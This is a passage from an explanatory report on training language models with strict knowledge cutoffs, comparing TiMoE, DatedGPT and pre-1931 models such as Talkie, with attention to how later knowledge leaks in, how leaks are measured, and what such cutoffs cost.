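Suppose, as an invented example, that somebody asks at the end of 2020 who coaches the Charlotte Hornets. The four experts up to 2019–20 give Steve Clifford probabilities of 0.3, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and James Borrego 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.6. The mask excludes experts trained on later text, so Charles Lee, who got the job in 2024, cannot come up as a leaked answer. Only the weights can favour newer experts over older ones. With equal weights, Clifford gets 0.40 and Borrego 0.18, so the mixture's top answer is a coach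 who had left two years earlier. If the newest expert has a weight of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, Borrego leads by 0.43 to 0.28.

Two-year windows also make the cutoff coarse. A model answering a question about 2021 should not use the 2021–22 expert, which trained on pages from 2022, so the newest text available to it is from 2020. The paper does not apply this rule consistently. One of its baselines answers each question with the expert whose window includes the year asked about, so for the first year of a window, that expert has already trained on text from the second. The router could also leak later information, because it trained on documents from all periods and uses the same settings for questions from any date, but the leak is probably slight because the router is so small.

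### Fifteen per cent fewer errors

To test the system, Faro and colleagues made TSQA, a set of 10,063 multiple-choice questions about facts that changed between 2013 and 2024. They built it from three existing datasets, including Zhao and colleagues' TAQA. Each question has one answer that is right for the given year, and the wrong answers are labelled past, future or irrelevant to show what kind of mistake a model makes. For a question about who coached the Hornets in 2019, choosing the 2024 coach would be a future error and choosing the 2015 coach would be a past error.

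The two versions with a trained router scored about three percentage points higher than open models with around 3 billion parameters, such as Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. The open models received the date in the prompt, which the tests of prompted cutoffs showed is a weaker safeguard. Faro and colleagues report that TiMoE cuts future-knowledge errors by up to 15%.

It is unclear how much of that figure concerns future answers, because the paper's conclusion applies the same 15% to temporally inconsistent answers in general, and its detailed discussion reports that the system is especially good at avoiding past and irrelevant answers. TSQA also lists the future answer among the options, so an expert that has never encountered it can still pick it by chance. A future error therefore does not prove leakage, and even a perfect mask would not eliminate such errors.

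Dividing the training data among experts lowered performance on general tests. CoAdapt averaged 49.6% across eight tests, while a single GPT-2 model trained on all the data averaged 52.5%. Faro and colleagues put the relative loss at 5.6%. Combining the experts barely helped on these tests, since taking the best single expert for each task gave 49.5%.

All six experts were active in that comparison. With an earlier date, fewer are active, and they were trained on much less text: 49 billion of the 100 billion tokens for questions from the end of 2018, and only 9 billion for questions from the end of 2014. Many pages in each window also predate it, which Faro and colleagues give as a reason each period's own facts may be underrepresented.

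### A model from 1930

If the cutoff is before the web existed, the training text has to come from paper. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions from before 1931. They chose that cutoff because works from before then are out of copyright in the United States. Other groups have built similar models. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents a Polish family and lists among its predecessors Ranke-4B, which has cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

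A book has no crawl date to guarantee that its text existed before the cutoff, so the cutoff is only as reliable as the library catalogue and the text itself. Levine and colleagues name two main dangers, modern documents with wrong dates and old documents with later additions. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives the example of a 1925 book with a new preface in its 1960 edition. If the catalogue dates that edition to 1925, the preface passes the filter. A modern editor's footnotes can get in the same way.

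Periodicals are a less obvious source of later text, because a catalogue can date a whole series by its first volume. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model called TypewriterLM mainly on the Harvard books that Cargnelutti and colleagues catalogued. An early version could explain the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced this to a likely source, the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, whose 1960s volumes were dated 1789, the year of the first volume. A report series on mineral resources that began in 1882 was probably the source of the model's information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918.

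Guessing a book's date can go badly wrong when the catalogue gives no year. To train a classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840, Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, first dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. Under this rule, the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, counted as a mention of the sixth-century Liang dynasty. When given the list of emperors' reign names up to the one current in 1840, the resulting model continued with the next. A second corpus, dated with the help of another language model, was much cleaner. But a search using signs of later text that had played no part in the cleaning still found at least four books from after 1840, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

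Transcription can also add modern information to old text. Levine and colleagues found that older scanning software makes so many errors that a model trained on its output achieves only 30% of the performance it would reach with human transcriptions and the same amount of computation. Simple cleaning raises this to 70%. Newer software based on AI models reads the pages more accurately but sometimes inserts modern facts.

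### Looking for leaks in Talkie

Before training, Levine and colleagues used a classifier to flag documents in the corpus with anachronistic words and phrases, but it missed some. An earlier version of the model, with 7 billion parameters, could identify Franklin D. Roosevelt as the president who took office in 1933 and name several of his laws. The 13-billion-parameter model can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

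They also measured how surprising the model finds nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events:

surprise = −(sum of log₂ p(token) over the description) / length of the description in bytes.

Surprise rose after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The curve shows that the cutoff mostly holds, but an average over hundreds of events can hide a few leaks. In Liu's tests of the second Chinese model, the same kind of measure did not reveal the late books that a search of the corpus had found. It also followed the coverage of the sources more closely than the intended date, starting to rise around 1820 instead of 1840 because the court chronicles in the corpus end then.

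Luo and colleagues tested Talkie by asking about 1,744 events from Wikipedia's timelines. An answer passed the strict test if it gave the right year and a correct detail that was not in the question. The lenient test required only the detail.

| Model | Before the cutoff, strict | Before, lenient | After, strict | After, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base model | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
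| Talkie, chatbot | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, base model | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, larger instruction set | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The Talkie chatbot's 0.9% is about nine of 1,025 later events, and a few of those may be lucky guesses. The low rates are only limited evidence against leaks. Talkie could not properly recall most events from before 1931 either, although its corpus must cover many of them at length. An event that slipped in through one misdated volume would be much harder to recall. One model had a strict score of zero even though its makers know that it has learned about the United Nations, which confirms that the test misses some leaks.

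Talkie's fine-tuning was less strict than its pretraining about keeping out modern influence. Levine and colleagues began with questions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge the model's replies, and later trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. The judge's average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5, but they acknowledge a modern influence on the model's behaviour. The smaller version wrote in listicles after this training. Luo and colleagues avoided much of this influence by limiting the answers to words from historical source passages, as DatedInstruct does, and having their own 1913 model write most of the questions.

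### Strictness, lost text and cost

The three projects give up different things for their cutoffs. A common rule of thumb puts the computation for training at 6 × parameters × tokens, which allows a rough comparison of what another cutoff would cost:

| | DatedGPT | TiMoE | Talkie |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the cutoff | Crawl year | Two-year crawl windows | Catalogue date and a classifier |
| Main known weakness | Modern model writes the instruction data | Window may run past the question's date | Misdated or later-edited documents, Claude as judge |
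| Text given up | Everything crawled after the cutoff | All windows that end after the date | Everything since 1930 |
| Training for one more cutoff | New model, about 8 × 10²⁰ operations | New expert, about 5 × 10¹⁹ on average | New model, about 2 × 10²² |

DatedGPT has the most reliable pretraining cutoff, because it depends only on the crawl year. Yan and colleagues used about 2,000 A100 GPU-hours for each of its twelve models, or 24,000 in total. TiMoE can add a period with about a sixteenth of the computation, but it has to run up to six experts to answer a question. Talkie needs a lot of computation mostly because of its size, and more computation could not replace the lost text. Its makers trained a second model with the same design and amount of computation on modern web pages, and it did better on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved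 the gap.

A single training run in chronological order can produce models with many cutoffs. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of FineWeb in order of date and saved a checkpoint for each year from 2013 to 2024. The early checkpoints therefore had much less training than the last one, while the DatedGPT models all had the same amount.

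Kelly and colleagues conclude that avoiding later knowledge reduces performance "very little". Their 2024 model scored 72.2% on HellaSwag, close to the 76.0% scored by Google's Gemma 3 4B, but over seven tests it averaged 58.1% and Gemma averaged 69.2%. Part of that gap must come from differences in data and training unrelated to dates, because a cutoff at the end of 2024 excludes very little of what Gemma could have used.

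For instruction tuning, they took ready-made collections and removed the examples that mention later events. When Yan and colleagues retrained the same base model on DatedInstruct instead, its average score on their seven tests rose from 40.3% to 44.0%, so a stricter instruction set does not necessarily make a model less capable.

### A cutoff without a sense of time

A model with a true cutoff doesn't have to decide which of its facts are too recent, since it has nothing later to exclude. It can therefore respect the date perfectly without containing any information about dates. In the equation for undated training, the cutoff T merely shortens the sum:

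p(answer | question) = Σ_{t ≤ T} p(t | question) × p(answer | question, t).

A model trained only on text up to T still mixes together the years before T. In the invented Hornets corpus, a model trained on each page dated up to the end of 2023 once would give Lee a probability of 0, but it would give Borrego 0.63 and Clifford 0.37, even though Clifford was the coach then. Getting answers as of 2019 requires picking the 2019 model. In TiMoE, the date controls a switch outside the experts that selects which ones to use.

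Such models also do not recognise where their knowledge stops. When asked about Claude Code, which was released in February 2025, the 2024 version of DatedGPT invented an answer. When asked about the world in 2026, Talkie described steamships that cross from London to New York in ten days. Duvenaud explained that Talkie has no system prompt to tell it the date and, as far as its makers can tell, cannot work out its own cutoff (Landymore, *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data*).

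A developer could combine a cutoff with date conditioning by putting the year at the start of each text in a corpus that ends in 1930. The model could then learn to tell text written in 1850 from text written in 1920, without training on anything from 1940. The catalogue errors could both let later text into the corpus and put the wrong year on text that belongs there.
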